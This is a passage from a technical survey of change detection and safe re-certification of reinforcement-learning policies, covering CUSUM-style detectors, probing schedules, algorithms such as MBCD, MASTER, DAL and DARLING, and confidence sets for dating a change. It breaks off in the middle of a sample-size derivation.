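The test needs about 19 tries of B in every row, and ε determines how long they take to collect. But probing lowers the reward for as long as the environment stays unchanged.

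A cleverer test cannot avoid the dependence on ε. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, prove this by reducing the whole record to a single fact, namely whether the alarm came before a deadline. Discarding information cannot add evidence, so

kl(p₁, p₀) ≤ Σ D_a × E[N_a]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of an alarm by the deadline with and without the change, D_a is the evidence from one use of action a, and E[N_a] is the expected number of times the program uses that action between the change and when the program stops. For a dormant change the right side is zero, so p₁ = p₀. If we allow a 1% chance of a false alarm and require only a 50% chance of detection, the left side is at least 1.61. The program must then try B at least 4.4 times on average, which takes 440 episodes at ε = 1%.

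Timing probes based on earlier results works much better than timing them at random. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposes a version of CUSUM that skips observations after results that suggest no change and observes continuously while the score is positive. In simulations, it detected changes much faster than deciding by coin toss when to observe, with the same share of observations.

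A simple version for the example keeps trying B while the score is at or above zero, then runs A for 22 episodes once the score falls below zero. Before any change, B accounts for about 10% of episodes, as in the second row of the table. But the average delay is about 40 episodes instead of 188, because most of the 19 tries come close together. For very small ε, the delay still grows as 1/ε because the program has to wait for its next try of B, but on average it waits for about one interval between tries instead of 19.

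Sometimes the usual action provides a little evidence of a change and another action provides more. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) limits how often the more informative action can be used before a change. Its algorithm starts with that action, switches to the less informative one when the detection score falls below zero, and switches back when the score recovers or after a set number of observations. Its worst-case detection delay is longer than if it always used the more informative action, but the difference does not grow with the run length. Random switching achieves only the average of the two actions' divergences, and it was slower in the paper's simulation.

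With many actions, the program also has to find out which ones reveal the change. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) shows that, if at least one action reveals the change, the best possible delay for long run lengths is log A divided by the largest divergence of any single action. Their procedure nearly achieves this delay by usually picking the action that looks most informative and exploring at random in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. Exploring with a fixed probability ε, as Gopalan and colleagues do, multiplies the delay by roughly 1/(1 − ε).

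*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learned optimal policy cannot be relied on to detect changes quickly, and that testing all actions in rotation is wasteful if the change affects only a few. It treats the evidence of change from each observation as a reward and uses a standard bandit rule, which favours actions that have given strong evidence on average or have been tried only a few times. The rule restarts at regular intervals because it would otherwise settle on whichever action looked best before the change. *FAST* (2026) also uses evidence as a reward, to choose groups of sensors. These methods assume that the program may choose actions purely to detect changes, which a certificate would rarely permit.

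### STAQL and its two-threshold variant

Chen and colleagues adapt the reward-detection trade-off to a program that has no model of its environment. Their basic algorithm is Single-Threshold Adaptive Q-Learning (STAQL).

1. Learn a policy by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward of each action in each state. Explore at random less and less often.
2. Once learning has settled, record the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the rewards over a baseline period.
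3. Update a score after every step. For a fall in rewards, the score is Wₙ = min(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Rₙ − μ₀ + ησ₀), where η sets how large a fall to tolerate.
4. When the score's absolute value exceeds a threshold, reset the table and the learning settings, and learn again.

The two-threshold variant, TTAQL, adds a lower threshold. Once the score passes it, the program runs a policy chosen for fast detection and stops updating the table. The program returns to the learned policy if the score falls back, and declares a change if the score passes the upper threshold.

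The main experiment simulates a warehouse with room for five items, Poisson demand and a change at step 1,000 of 5,000. The detection policy keeps the warehouse full, so a rise in demand shows up in sales instead of going unnoticed when stock runs out. Chen and colleagues first compared this policy with the learned one, averaging over 10,000 runs with false-alarm rates of about 1% or less. The table gives the delays in steps for the larger of the two η values tried in each case.

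| Average demand, before and after | Warehouse kept full | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1.8 | 96 | 228 |
| 3 to 1 | 49 | 165 |
| 3.5 to 2.5 | 89 | 170 |
| 2 to 4 | 19 | 175 |
| 1.5 to 3.5 | 13 | 95 |
| 2 to 3 | 63 | 344 |

Keeping the warehouse full helps most when demand rises, as expected from the argument about empty shelves, but the test's settings can affect the delay as much as the policy does. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, lowering η from 0.92 to 0.7 cut the learned policy's delay from 228 to 53, shorter than the full warehouse's delay of 96 at η = 0.92. When demand fell from 3 to 1, the lower η nearly closed the gap, with delays of 17.5 and 22.

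Chen and colleagues call keeping the warehouse full a universal detection policy for inventory control. They support this with an intuitive argument and, in each case, a comparison with only one other policy, so an even faster policy may exist.

TTAQL also earned more total reward than STAQL in the two warehouses where Chen and colleagues compared them, with room for five and seven items. Demand fell in both. The averages exclude runs with false alarms, so they leave out any reward lost to those alarms. TTAQL keeps comparing rewards with a baseline from the learned policy, even while the detection policy is running. Holding costs are higher when the warehouse is full, which can lower rewards and push the score towards an alarm even if demand hasn't changed. Part of TTAQL's speed may therefore come from the policy switch itself, although Chen and colleagues kept false alarms at roughly 1%.

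They argue theoretically that detecting the change and then switching policies is ε-optimal, meaning that its reward comes within a small margin of the reward of an oracle that knows the change-point and runs the best policy on each side of it. (This ε is unrelated to the share of probes.) If no reward exceeds M, the program loses at most about M per step of delay, plus a small constant. The delay and the resulting loss are small when the information number is large.

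The proof is only a sketch, and it covers a single late change with known transition functions before and after it. STAQL runs without either function and monitors only rewards, so the result does not apply to it. The result also requires a large information number, which excludes the hard case of a dormant change, where the number is zero and the bound on the loss is infinite.

Two thresholds do not solve this problem either, because under a dormant change the score passes the lower threshold exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. The program needs to do some probing even when the score has not passed that threshold. In the inventory experiments, Q-learning did a little of this probing because it continued to explore at random in 5% of steps.

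### Probing without breaking the certificate

Better detection often requires actions that the certificate does not cover. In the example, each try of B reduces expected successes by 0.4 before the change and by 0.8 after B's success rate falls to 10%. Gerogiannis and colleagues schedule whole episodes of uniformly random actions, which reach every action but need not pass any safety test. Chen and colleagues' detection policy has no certificate either.

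The program can probe using only certified policies by choosing at the start of each episode whether to run "always A" or the fallback, a coin toss between A and B. If "always A" is no worse than the fallback, any such mixture is also no worse than the fallback, so the original certificate covers it. Running the coin toss in 20% of episodes chooses B in 10% and lowers the overall success rate from 90% to 86%. The adaptive schedule for B would break this rule, because it runs "always B", which succeeds only 50% of the time, for several episodes in a row. Using the coin toss for those episodes keeps the certificate valid but roughly doubles the number of probing episodes.

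This protection covers only average performance, so a single probe can still do serious harm if one bad action is dangerous, as with an insulin dose. It also reveals changes only in actions that the fallback takes. The fallback in the example tries both actions, but a cautious human-designed policy may avoid the ones whose effects have changed.

Probing a simulator is harmless, but a simulator built before the change behaves the same whether or not the real environment has changed, so, as with dormant changes, its output cannot reveal the change. It can still help people choose which real probes would be informative and estimate how much harm they might do. Nguyen and Huynh cite earlier work that uses a simulator to design real-world experiments in this way.

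The program could also probe when failures do little harm, such as when a robot is between jobs. Nguyen and Huynh's setting is close to this, since the program gets a limited number of tests before it learns its next task. They evaluated their method in simulators, where a harmful probe hurts no one. Tests at quiet times also reveal a change only if it is present then. For example, a fault that appears under a heavy load might not appear during a gentle test.

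Sometimes no probe is necessary. Chen and colleagues note that external sensors can often detect changes in weather, road friction or traffic for a self-driving car. A sensor gives the program more to observe, so a change that did not show in the old record may become visible without any risky action. They add that there may be no such sensor for a shift in customers' preferences, so the program would have to learn of it from the results of its own actions.

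## Learners that detect a change and restart

After detecting a change, a program has to decide which policy to run next and how much of its earlier learning to keep. STAQL resets its action values and learns again. The table shows four more elaborate algorithms. They are designed to earn high total reward, and none runs a safety test before changing policy.

| Algorithm | What it monitors | What triggers an alarm | What it discards | What it runs next |
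|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCD | Every next state and reward | Another model explains recent steps much better than the current one | Simulated data only | A stored policy, or a copy of the current one |
| MASTER | Rewards, compared with what the theory predicts for a fixed environment | A shortfall larger than the theory allows | The learner's progress | A fresh learner |
| DAL | Average rewards of selected actions | A shift in any of these averages | The learner's progress and all detection records | A fresh learner |
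| DARLING | Rewards and next states in episodes of random actions | A shift in any of them | The learner's progress and all detection records | A fresh learner |

### One model and one policy per environment

Alegre and colleagues designed Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD) for environments that may return to an earlier form, for example when a robot's joint fails and later works again. They call each fixed environment a context. For every context, MBCD stores a record of past steps, a policy, and five neural networks that together predict a bell curve of likely next states and rewards.

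1. Calculate how probable the observed next state and reward were under the current context's model and under each of the other stored models.
2. Use these probabilities to update a CUSUM score for each of the other contexts.
3. Update one more score, for a new context that matches none of the stored ones.
4. If any score exceeds the threshold h, switch to the context with the highest score and reset all the scores.

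If the highest score belongs to a stored context, the program resumes that context's policy at once. If it belongs to a new context, the program creates new networks with an empty record and continues with a copy of the policy it was already running. It then improves this copy using both real steps and steps simulated by the networks. It doesn't test for changes in a new context until the five networks' predictions largely agree. Alegre and colleagues consider some warm-up of this kind unavoidable, because any method would fail if contexts could change arbitrarily fast.

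Reusing a policy saves the time needed to relearn it, but the program picks the closest stored context, which may not match exactly. Suppose action A succeeded 90% of the time in one stored context and 50% in the current one, and the rate now changes to 75%. On average, each try of A favours the 90% model by 0.04, so the old context's score climbs. The program would eventually restore the old policy unless the new-context score reached the threshold first. A certificate earned when A succeeded 90% of the time would not cover an environment where it succeeds 75% of the time.

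### Does MBCD limit false alarms?

Alegre and colleagues use the standard rule h = |log α| to limit MBCD's false-alarm rate to α. The rule requires the likelihood ratio to average 1 when nothing has changed. The scores for stored contexts do so if the current context's model is exactly right. With K other stored contexts, the average run length before any of these scores triggers a false alarm is then at least eʰ/K.

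The new-context score doesn't meet the requirement. The program has no model of a context it has never encountered, so MBCD assumes that such a model's prediction would have missed the actual observation by δ standard deviations, whatever the observation was. Suppose the program predicts a single number, and let z be the current model's error in standard deviations. At the observed value, the current model's bell curve has a height proportional to exp(−z²/2), while the hypothetical curve always has a height proportional to exp(−δ²/2). The score therefore changes by

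ℓ = (z² − δ²)/2

A curve with the same height at every possible observation has infinite total area, so it is not a probability distribution. The average of exp(ℓ) is therefore infinite when nothing has changed, and the standard proof gives no bound on false alarms.

A slightly weaker limit still holds if the current model is exact. The average of exp(θℓ) is finite for any θ below 1. For δ = 2, the value in the main experiments, this average equals 1 at θ ≈ 0.98. The gambler argument then gives an average run length of at least about exp(0.98h). With h = 100, this guarantee is about one-seventh of the standard one but still exceeds 10⁴² steps.

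Errors in the model matter much more. If the actual prediction errors are typically twice as large as the model's standard deviation, z² averages 4 and the score's average change per step is zero. The score then reaches 100 by chance after roughly 1,400 steps, although the environment hasn't changed. With the same model error, an ordinary CUSUM test for an upward shift of two standard deviations would run for more than 10¹⁰ steps on average before a false alarm. MBCD uses five networks, which reduces the risk of such overconfidence but doesn't rule it out.

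The new-context score can also miss real changes. If the true average moves by m standard deviations, the score's average step is (m² + 1 − δ²)/2, which at δ = 2 is positive only if m is above 1.7. For the ordinary CUSUM test, m only has to exceed 1. The threshold rises with the number of predicted quantities, because MBCD's formula shifts all of them at once. The simulated robot in the experiments has 17 state variables and a reward. A change that affected only one of these 18 numbers would have to move it by more than 7.3 standard deviations to make the average step positive.

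### MBCD in simulation

That robot, Half-Cheetah, has two legs and six joints, and its task is to run at a target speed without using too much force. Alegre and colleagues changed its environment by adding a headwind, disabling or reversing a joint, or choosing a new target speed. They compared MBCD with MBPO, which is similar but keeps a single model and policy, and with SAC, which learns without a model.

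When a context first appeared, MBCD and MBPO did about equally well, and both lost reward while they adapted. When contexts recurred, from about step 160,000, MBCD restored the matching policy and was soon close to optimal again, while MBPO did worse because its single model had mixed the contexts together. SAC learned too slowly to do well in any of them. MBCD handled the headwind with its model of the default environment. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind changed the robot's movements too little to matter, and the reward barely suffered. A program that also had to maintain certificates would need to check that the policy still performed at least as well as the fallback, because even a small change in movement can make it worse.

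In another test, after training, the context changed every 25 steps. MBCD earned nearly as much as an oracle that detected changes without delay and had the best policy for every context. MBCD can reach its threshold of 100 quickly because each step of the robot provides 18 numbers, and a reversed joint makes the old model's predictions badly wrong. A score that gains about 20 per step reaches 100 in five steps, whereas the delay law would give 196 episodes for "always A" at the same threshold.

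The other comparison was with two meta-learning methods, which train on many sample contexts in advance so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. When random joints failed every 100 steps, MBCD earned more reward on average, but its results varied more between runs. In a simulated maze whose walls and goal could move, the meta-learning methods did poorly when the contexts differed from those in training, while MBCD recovered after a short adaptation. Alegre and colleagues ran most experiments with 20 random seeds, but used only 7 for the first Half-Cheetah comparison and one of the maze comparisons. These results support the claim that MBCD reacts quickly, but they can't confirm its false-alarm limit, because at h = 100 the limit is about one alarm in 10⁴³ steps.

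### MASTER and the size of its thresholds

MBCD has no proved limit on how much reward it loses overall. Theorists usually measure this loss by the dynamic regret, which compares the policy πₜ in each episode with the best policy for that episode's environment:

regret = Σ ( best possible performance in Mₜ − ρ(πₜ, Mₜ) )

In the two-action example, "always A" has a regret per episode of 0 before the swap and 0.4 after it. The coin toss has a regret of 0.2 per episode throughout.

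MASTER, which Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published in 2021, was designed to keep this regret low without information about the number, timing or size of the changes. It takes a learner with a known regret limit for fixed environments and checks whether the rewards are consistent with that limit. If the rewards are too low, MASTER restarts the learner.

MASTER also starts fresh copies of the learner at random times. It divides time into blocks of 2ⁿ episodes and each block into slots of different lengths. Each slot gets its own copy with a probability that depends on how fast the learner's average regret falls. If that average falls as 1/√t, a block of 1,024 episodes contains 64 slots of 16 episodes, each of which gets a copy with probability 1/8. A fresh copy tries all the actions again, so it can reveal that a neglected action has improved.

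In the *DARLING* paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm in tasks with a finite number of states until after at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes. For their simplest experiments, the minimum is 7.7 × 10²⁰. Even at a thousandth of a second per episode, 10¹⁹ episodes would take over 300 million years.

The margins in MASTER's analysis suggest why. The analysis multiplies the learner's average regret limit by 6(log₂ T + 1) log(T/δ), where T is the total number of episodes and δ is the allowed error probability. It treats the running copy as clearly outdated only if the best possible return exceeds that copy's estimate by 12 times this product. If returns lie between 0 and 1, δ is 0.01, and the average regret limit after t episodes is just 1/√t, the required gap stays above 1, the largest gap possible, for about 4 billion episodes. Regret limits are larger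 for tasks with many states and steps, so the wait is longer.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also dispute the proof of MASTER's regret limit. One lemma uses the preset probability (1/8 in the example above) that a copy starts at episode t, but it considers only cases in which the block is still running at episode t. Alarms can end a block early, and whether an alarm occurs depends on which copies have started. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore argue that, in these cases, the preset probability no longer applies and the draws are no longer independent. They doubt that the proof can be easily repaired.

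The error may be narrower than they suggest. Whether the block is still running at episode t depends only on alarms before t, which the draw for t can't affect, so conditioning on this alone should leave the draw's probability unchanged. But the lemma also conditions on the output of the copy running at t, which does depend on the draw, so the proof needs at least a more careful argument. Gerogiannis and colleagues repeat in their DAL paper that the published proof is invalid, but they cite the DARLING paper, so this isn't independent confirmation.

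### Separating the learner from the detector

Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) avoids MASTER's indirect test by monitoring the environment itself. Gerogiannis and colleagues developed it for bandit problems, in which each round consists of a single choice, as in the two-action example. It has three parts that people can replace independently:

- a learner designed for fixed environments
- a change detector, such as the GLR or GSR test
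- a schedule of forced tries that supplies the detector with data

After a restart, the program tries each action on a fixed list once, lets the learner choose for a long stretch, and then repeats the cycle. When an alarm occurs, the program resets the learner and clears the detection records. In the basic version, the learner never uses the results of these forced tries, so its regret bound for fixed environments still applies between restarts.

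The list of actions to check for changes can be short if rewards have a known structure. In one simulation, each of 100 actions is described by ten numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Checking ten suitably chosen actions is enough, because any change in the weights changes the average reward of at least one of them. If the program instead picks three items out of eight and observes only their combined reward, a rise in one item can cancel a fall in another. Three combinations would be enough to include every item, but DAL uses eight, chosen so that their totals determine each item's value.

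The regret limit follows from dividing the run into stretches. Suppose the learner's regret in a fixed environment grows as C√n over n episodes. With N changes spread evenly over T episodes, there are N + 1 stretches, and restarting at each change gives a total of

(N + 1) × C√(T/(N + 1)) = C√((N + 1)T)

Nine changes thus multiply the regret by √10, or about 3.2. DAL achieves the same growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, without being told when the changes happen. This holds only if the changes are far enough apart, affect the monitored averages, and are large enough to detect.

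Gerogiannis and colleagues tested the detector using only the forced tries, in simulations with ten monitored actions and an average of 9.3 changes per 50,000-round run. When the program tried the actions in rotation, it detected an average of 5.1 changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. Favouring actions that had recently provided more evidence of change raised this to 6.3 changes and cut the mean delay to 1,030 rounds, but regret was about the same (3,083, compared with 3,055 for rotation).

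In runs of a million rounds, where stable stretches are longer, favouring informative actions cut the mean detection delay from 7,482 to 3,288 rounds and the regret by 13%. It detected 13.9 of 15.7 changes on average, compared with 13.1 for rotation. The delays cover only detected changes, so they understate how long an outdated policy may run.

The main comparisons tested a variant of DAL that also gives the detector the learner's own observations whenever the number of actions is finite. The theorem does not cover this variant, but the extra observations were probably essential. With 50,000 rounds and ten monitored actions, the theorem's schedule has a cycle of about 166,000 rounds, so it would force each action only once. DAL had the lowest or nearly the lowest regret in most comparisons, including tests built from nine real data sets, such as records of advertising clicks and clinical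 trials. Under faster drift, a method that gradually discounts old data had lower regret than DAL in two of the three kinds of problem tested.

### DARLING's regret limit

DARLING extends DAL to tasks with several states and steps. Only the detector uses the results of its random probing episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, its regret is at most of order

√(SAH³NT)

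apart from logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N the number of changes and T the number of episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step.

The main steps of the proof show how often the program should probe. If it probes in a fraction α of episodes, it loses at most HαT in reward by probing. Each detection delay is proportional to 1/α, so the total reward lost to delays is proportional to N/α. The two losses balance when α is proportional to √(N/T). The program doesn't know N, so it starts with a low probing rate and raises it in proportion to the square root of the number of restarts so far.

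No algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Gerogiannis and colleagues divide the run into N + 1 stretches and consider pairs of environments that differ within each stretch only in that one action, in one state at one step, is slightly better in one environment than in the other. They choose the combination of action, state and step that the algorithm tries least, so its data can barely distinguish the two environments and it must lose reward in at least one of them. Adding up the losses gives a lower limit of the same order, √(SAH³NT).

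Earlier algorithms with valid proofs have regret bounds that grow faster with T than DARLING's. With N = 10 changes in T = 1 million episodes, and ignoring all other factors, DARLING's √(NT) is about 3,200. RestartQ-UCB needs the number of changes to set its restart schedule, and its bound of N^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 21,500. A version that doesn't need this number has an additional T^(3/4) term, which alone is about 31,600. MASTER's disputed bound grows at the same rate in N and T as DARLING's but is larger by a factor of H.

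### States that are hard to reach and changes that come too soon

DARLING first assumes that random actions reach every state at every step with at least some probability p. This is hard to satisfy in tasks that require a precise sequence of actions. If only one sequence of ten binary choices leads to a state, random actions reach it in about one episode out of 1,024, and DARLING needs about 2,048 probing episodes to observe one particular action there once. Taken literally, the assumption also fails whenever episodes begin in a known state, because no other state can occur at the first step, so it makes sense only for the states that can occur at each step.

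The second assumption is that the environment stays fixed long enough between changes. To collect n observations of one action in one state, the program needs about

A × n / (p × α)

episodes. The two-action example has only one state, so p = 1 and A = 2. With the threshold that Huang and Veeravalli proved safe, detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 requires at least 2,900 or so observations before the change. But DARLING's probing rate falls as the planned number of episodes grows. The whole run would have to last nearly 10¹⁴ episodes to fit even one stable stretch of the required length.

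This limits where the regret theorem applies. DARLING's detector can raise an alarm much sooner, whereas MASTER's tests need at least 10¹⁹ episodes to raise any alarm. Still, DARLING's proof gives no guarantee over any practical number of episodes for a problem this simple.

### DARLING's experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DARLING with earlier algorithms on ten simulated tasks over 50,000 episodes. Five tasks were tabular, with finite sets of states and actions. In the other five, which were linear, rewards and transitions depended linearly on known features. Stable stretches averaged about 76, 660 or 5,700 episodes, depending on the setting, so the setting with the most frequent changes had around 659 of them. DARLING earned the most total reward in every setting with sudden changes and also did well under gradual drift. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode on the tabular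 tasks and 1.67 on the linear ones.

One of the tasks is a "combination lock" with two paths. At each step along a path, only one action leads further, and any other action leads to a trap that gives a small steady reward. The reward is 1 at the end of one path and 0.25 at the end of the other, and every change swaps the two. After a change, an algorithm that has learned the better path must find out that the other one now has the higher reward.

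The description of the algorithm doesn't easily explain DARLING's success on this task. Gerogiannis and colleagues say they used the probing rate from the theorem. For the lock's 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, that rate is one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole run. Their detector needs at least 14 observations of the same kind to raise an alarm, even if the outcomes switch from all failures to all successes, so DARLING would never have restarted with probing data alone. The program may also have used the learner's observations, as in DAL's main experiments, or the base learner may have earned much of the reward without restarting.

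The experiments also used lower thresholds than the theory requires. After 100 observations, the threshold is about 12, compared with about 56 for the proved version at the same error probability. That probability was 1/√T, or 0.4% for each monitored quantity, and the lock has 1,100 of them. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so even the proved threshold would not have guaranteed few false alarms. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all the experiments violate the theorem's assumptions. The results are therefore evidence that DARLING can work well in simulation, and the theorem is a separate result about very long runs.

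DARLING also restarts after harmless changes, such as a swap of two equally good states. A test could ignore such swaps by comparing the optimal action values (the best long-term return available after each action in each state) before and after a possible change. But it would still signal a change if action A's success rate fell from 90% to 80% while action B's stayed at 50%, even though "always A" would remain the best policy.

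### Low regret with unsafe updates

Even a perfect regret guarantee would not make each new policy safe. Suppose the success rates of actions A and B swap and then stay fixed for 1,000 episodes. A simple learner restarts immediately, tries each action 50 times, and keeps the one that did better, which is almost certainly B. Another program runs the coin-tossing fallback for all 1,000 episodes.

| Program | Regret over 1,000 episodes | Episodes with a policy worse than the fallback |
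|---|---|---|
| Restarted learner | 20 | 50 |
| Fallback only | 200 | 0 |

The learner has a tenth of the fallback's regret, but after every restart it is certain to run a policy worse than the fallback. A safety test at α = 0.05 would limit the chance of this to 5%.

A regret limit restricts only the total loss, so it allows some bad episodes. In this example, with 10 changes in 10,000 episodes, DARLING's formula gives a regret of about 450, leaving out constants and logarithms. Each episode of the worse action adds 0.4, so that total would allow more than 1,100 such episodes, at any time. In practice, many of them come just after a restart, including one caused by a false alarm, because the learner has discarded its data and must try everything again.

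MBCD avoids relearning when a context returns, but in a new context it continues with a copy of the old policy. In the example, "always A" would keep running at 50% after the alarm. Later updates to the policy don't have to pass a safety test either.

Random probing can also be unsafe. The two-action example does not show this because its coin-tossing fallback already chooses actions uniformly at random. With a third action that always failed and that the fallback never used, random actions would succeed only 47% of the time. This would barely affect the regret, because only one episode in several thousand is used for probing.

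DAL and DARLING don't depend on restarting a learner in this way. Their detector is separate from the learner, so after an alarm a program could run the fallback and treat the learner's policy only as a candidate. To certify that candidate, the program would have to determine which data were collected after the change.

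## Dating the change and certifying a policy again

An alarm usually comes some time after the change. In the 12-episode run that illustrated the cumulative-sum test, the environment changed after the fifth episode, but the alarm alone doesn't show that. Before the program can certify a policy again, it has to select which episodes to use. It also has to allow for the fact that the alarm went off only because some recent outcomes were unusual.

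### What old episodes do to the test

Suppose a share f of the test data comes from before the change, and write Δ_old and Δ_new for the candidate's true advantage over the fallback before and after it. The test then estimates

f × Δ_old + (1 − f) × Δ_new

instead of Δ_new, an error of f × (Δ_old − Δ_new). Gathering more data reduces this error only if it reduces f.

After the swap, "always A" looks better than the coin toss only if more than half of the test data are old. A smaller share of old data can cause a wrong approval when the candidate is only slightly worse than the fallback. Suppose a different jump leaves both actions succeeding about 70% of the time, with A very slightly worse than B, so that "always A" is very slightly worse than the coin toss. If 10% of the test data are old, "always A" has an average advantage of about 0.02 in the data. It then passes a t-test with a nominal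 error rate of 5% about 19% of the time with 1,000 episodes and about 77% of the time with 10,000. The rate rises because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Old data can also hide a real improvement. The replacement policy, which picks B three times out of four, was 0.1 worse than the fallback before the swap and is 0.1 better after it. If a quarter of the data are from before the swap, its apparent gain shrinks to 0.05, and certifying it takes four times as many episodes.

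### Confidence sets for the change-point

One way to exclude data from before the change is to estimate when the change happened. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives a method for computing a set of plausible change-points after a detector raises an alarm. The method works with any detector that can be run on simulated data. Its basic version needs the recorded outcomes, an error level α, and the distributions of outcomes before and after the change.

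1. Simulate many streams in which nothing changes, run the detector on each, and record the share r_t of streams that reach episode t without an earlier alarm.
2. For each episode t up to the real alarm, calculate a score M_t for how badly t fits as the change-point. The score is high if outcomes just before t look like the new environment, or if outcomes from t onwards look like the old one.
3. Simulate many streams that do change at t, run the detector on them, and calculate the same score for each.
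4. Keep t in the set unless its real score is among the highest fraction α × r_t of the simulated scores.

A simpler version skips the third step and keeps t whenever M_t is below 2/(α × r_t). This threshold follows from the gambler argument behind CUSUM. M_t is the larger of two likelihood ratios, one running backwards from t and one forwards. If t is the true change-point, each ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler placing fair bets, so each reaches 2/α with probability at most α/2.

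With ν for the change-point, τ for the alarm and C for the set, the guarantee is

Pr( ν is in C | τ ≥ ν ) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee covers only the runs in which no false alarm came before the change, which is why the factor r_t is needed. For the conditional error to stay below α, the probability of having no false alarm before ν and then missing ν must stay below α × Pr(τ ≥ ν). Whether an alarm comes before ν depends only on the old environment, so the simulations without a change provide Pr(τ ≥ ν). The sets get wider when a change comes late compared with the average run length. With an average run length of 1,000 episodes and a change at episode 3,000, r_t is about 5%, so an error level of 10% becomes 0.5% for that date.

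Saha and Ramdas prove that the condition is necessary if the detector has a finite average run length. Such a detector eventually raises an alarm even if nothing changes, and a set of dates up to the alarm cannot contain the date of a change that has not yet happened. In one of their simulations, with the change at observation 500, the set contained the true date in 90.2% of the runs without a false alarm but in only 54.6% of all runs, because about 40% of runs had a false alarm before the change.

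The condition does little harm to certification. After a false alarm the environment is still the same, so there are no outdated episodes to exclude. Over all runs, the probability that episodes recorded after the latest date in the set include any from before the change is therefore at most α.

Measured coverage was close to the 90% target. Saha and Ramdas used bell-curve data whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, with 500 runs for each of two change-points. They ran CUSUM with its threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Coverage was 94.8% and 94.2% with the simpler threshold for the sets, and 90.6% and 90.8% with the simulated one. The sets contained 9 to 12 dates on average, roughly as many as the 13 observations it took to detect the change. When the method was given only a range for each mean, coverage was 94 to 98% and the sets grew to 15 to 24 dates. An older method, which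 relies on large-sample approximations for CUSUM, covered the true date only 77 to 84% of the time.

In the 12-episode run, the simpler threshold at α = 0.1 is about 20, and the set consists of episodes 1 to 8, which include the true change-point, episode 6. The set excludes episodes 9 to 12 because too many failures had already occurred by then. It can't exclude the earliest episodes because only five episodes came from the old environment.

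The basic method needs the distributions before and after the change, and its extensions need two separate families of distributions, one for each period. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement by using ranks. To find the latest plausible date, the program takes each candidate date t, goes backwards through the outcomes before t, and ranks each one among those it has already passed. If all of them came from the old environment, every rank is equally likely. If the change came earlier than t, the ranks follow a pattern that the program can bet on, and it rejects t once its winnings are large enough. The method assumes that the order of outcomes within each environment carries no information. This is true of separate episodes under one fixed policy, but generally not while the policy is still learning.

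### Why the data behind the alarm mislead

Saha and Ramdas suggest that a learning system can retrain on the data that follow the latest plausible date of the change. Running a safety test on the same data is riskier, because the outcomes affect when the alarm goes off. In the 12-episode run, the latest plausible date is episode 8, and episodes 8 to 12 were a failure, a failure, a success and two more failures. All five came from the new environment, where A succeeds half the time, but it succeeded in only 20% of them. The record stops at episode 12 because enough failures had accumulated to trigger the alarm, which would have come later with a more typical mix of outcomes.

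This can make a candidate look better than it is. If the program wrongly estimated A's success rate at 20% and correctly estimated B's at 90%, it would estimate 55% for the coin toss and 72.5% for the replacement. The true rates are 70% and 80%, so the replacement would appear to gain 17.5 percentage points when the real gain is 10.

Saha and Ramdas warn in their earlier paper that data from the latest plausible date up to the alarm don't give a valid confidence interval, because the outcomes determine both ends of the window. They instead use confidence sequences, which stay valid whenever the alarm comes. The program computes a confidence sequence from each date in the set to the alarm and takes the union of the resulting intervals. If the set misses the true change-point with probability at most α and the sequence that starts there fails with probability at most η, the union is wrong with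 probability at most α + η, again given no earlier false alarm. To be certified, the candidate therefore has to pass for every plausible date.

Testing only on episodes from after the alarm is simpler. The decision to raise the alarm depends only on past outcomes, so if episodes are independent and the environment stays fixed, the later episodes are an ordinary sample from it. This holds whether the alarm was real or false, and it doesn't require estimating when the change happened. This method discards the data from the detection delay, about 14 episodes for "always A" at a run length of 1,000, but those episodes contain no B and would hardly help to evaluate the replacement.

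Dating the change is more useful when the delay is long. After a fall from 60% to 50%, the delay law predicts a delay of about 340 episodes, which may be more than the safety test needs. Even then, the program can avoid the selection problem by using the older episodes only to look for a candidate and testing it on fresh ones.

### The procedure after an alarm

A program that follows these rules would re-certify a policy like this.

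1. Switch to the fallback and start a new record.
2. Restart the change detector on the fallback's outcomes, with a separate score for each action.
3. Choose one candidate, using part of the new record and any earlier data that seem relevant.
4. Run the safety test on the rest of the new record, which has played no part in that choice.
5. Deploy the candidate if it passes. Otherwise, keep the fallback, gather more episodes and test again with a smaller error allowance.
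6. If the detector raises another alarm, discard the new record and start again.

The last step is necessary because the environment may jump again while the program is gathering data. If a second jump came after 250 of 300 episodes, five-sixths of the data would be out of date. The detector takes time to register a jump, so it can still miss one in the last few episodes.

### How many episodes a new certificate needs

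Suppose someone runs the candidate and the fallback for n episodes each, with returns between 0 and 1. Under Chandak and colleagues' rule, which compares two bounds with an error of α/2 each, Hoeffding's inequality places each bound √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) away from the observed average, so an observed gain of Δ is enough once

n ≥ 2 ln(2/α) / Δ²

At α = 0.05, a gain of 0.1 takes about 740 episodes per policy and a gain of 0.2 about 184.

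These figures assume that someone runs the uncertified candidate for hundreds of episodes, which is what the safety test is meant to prevent. Importance weighting lets the program evaluate both policies on the fallback's episodes. If the largest weight is w_max, a weighted return can be anywhere from 0 to w_max, so the candidate's bound lies w_max times as far from its average. The requirement becomes
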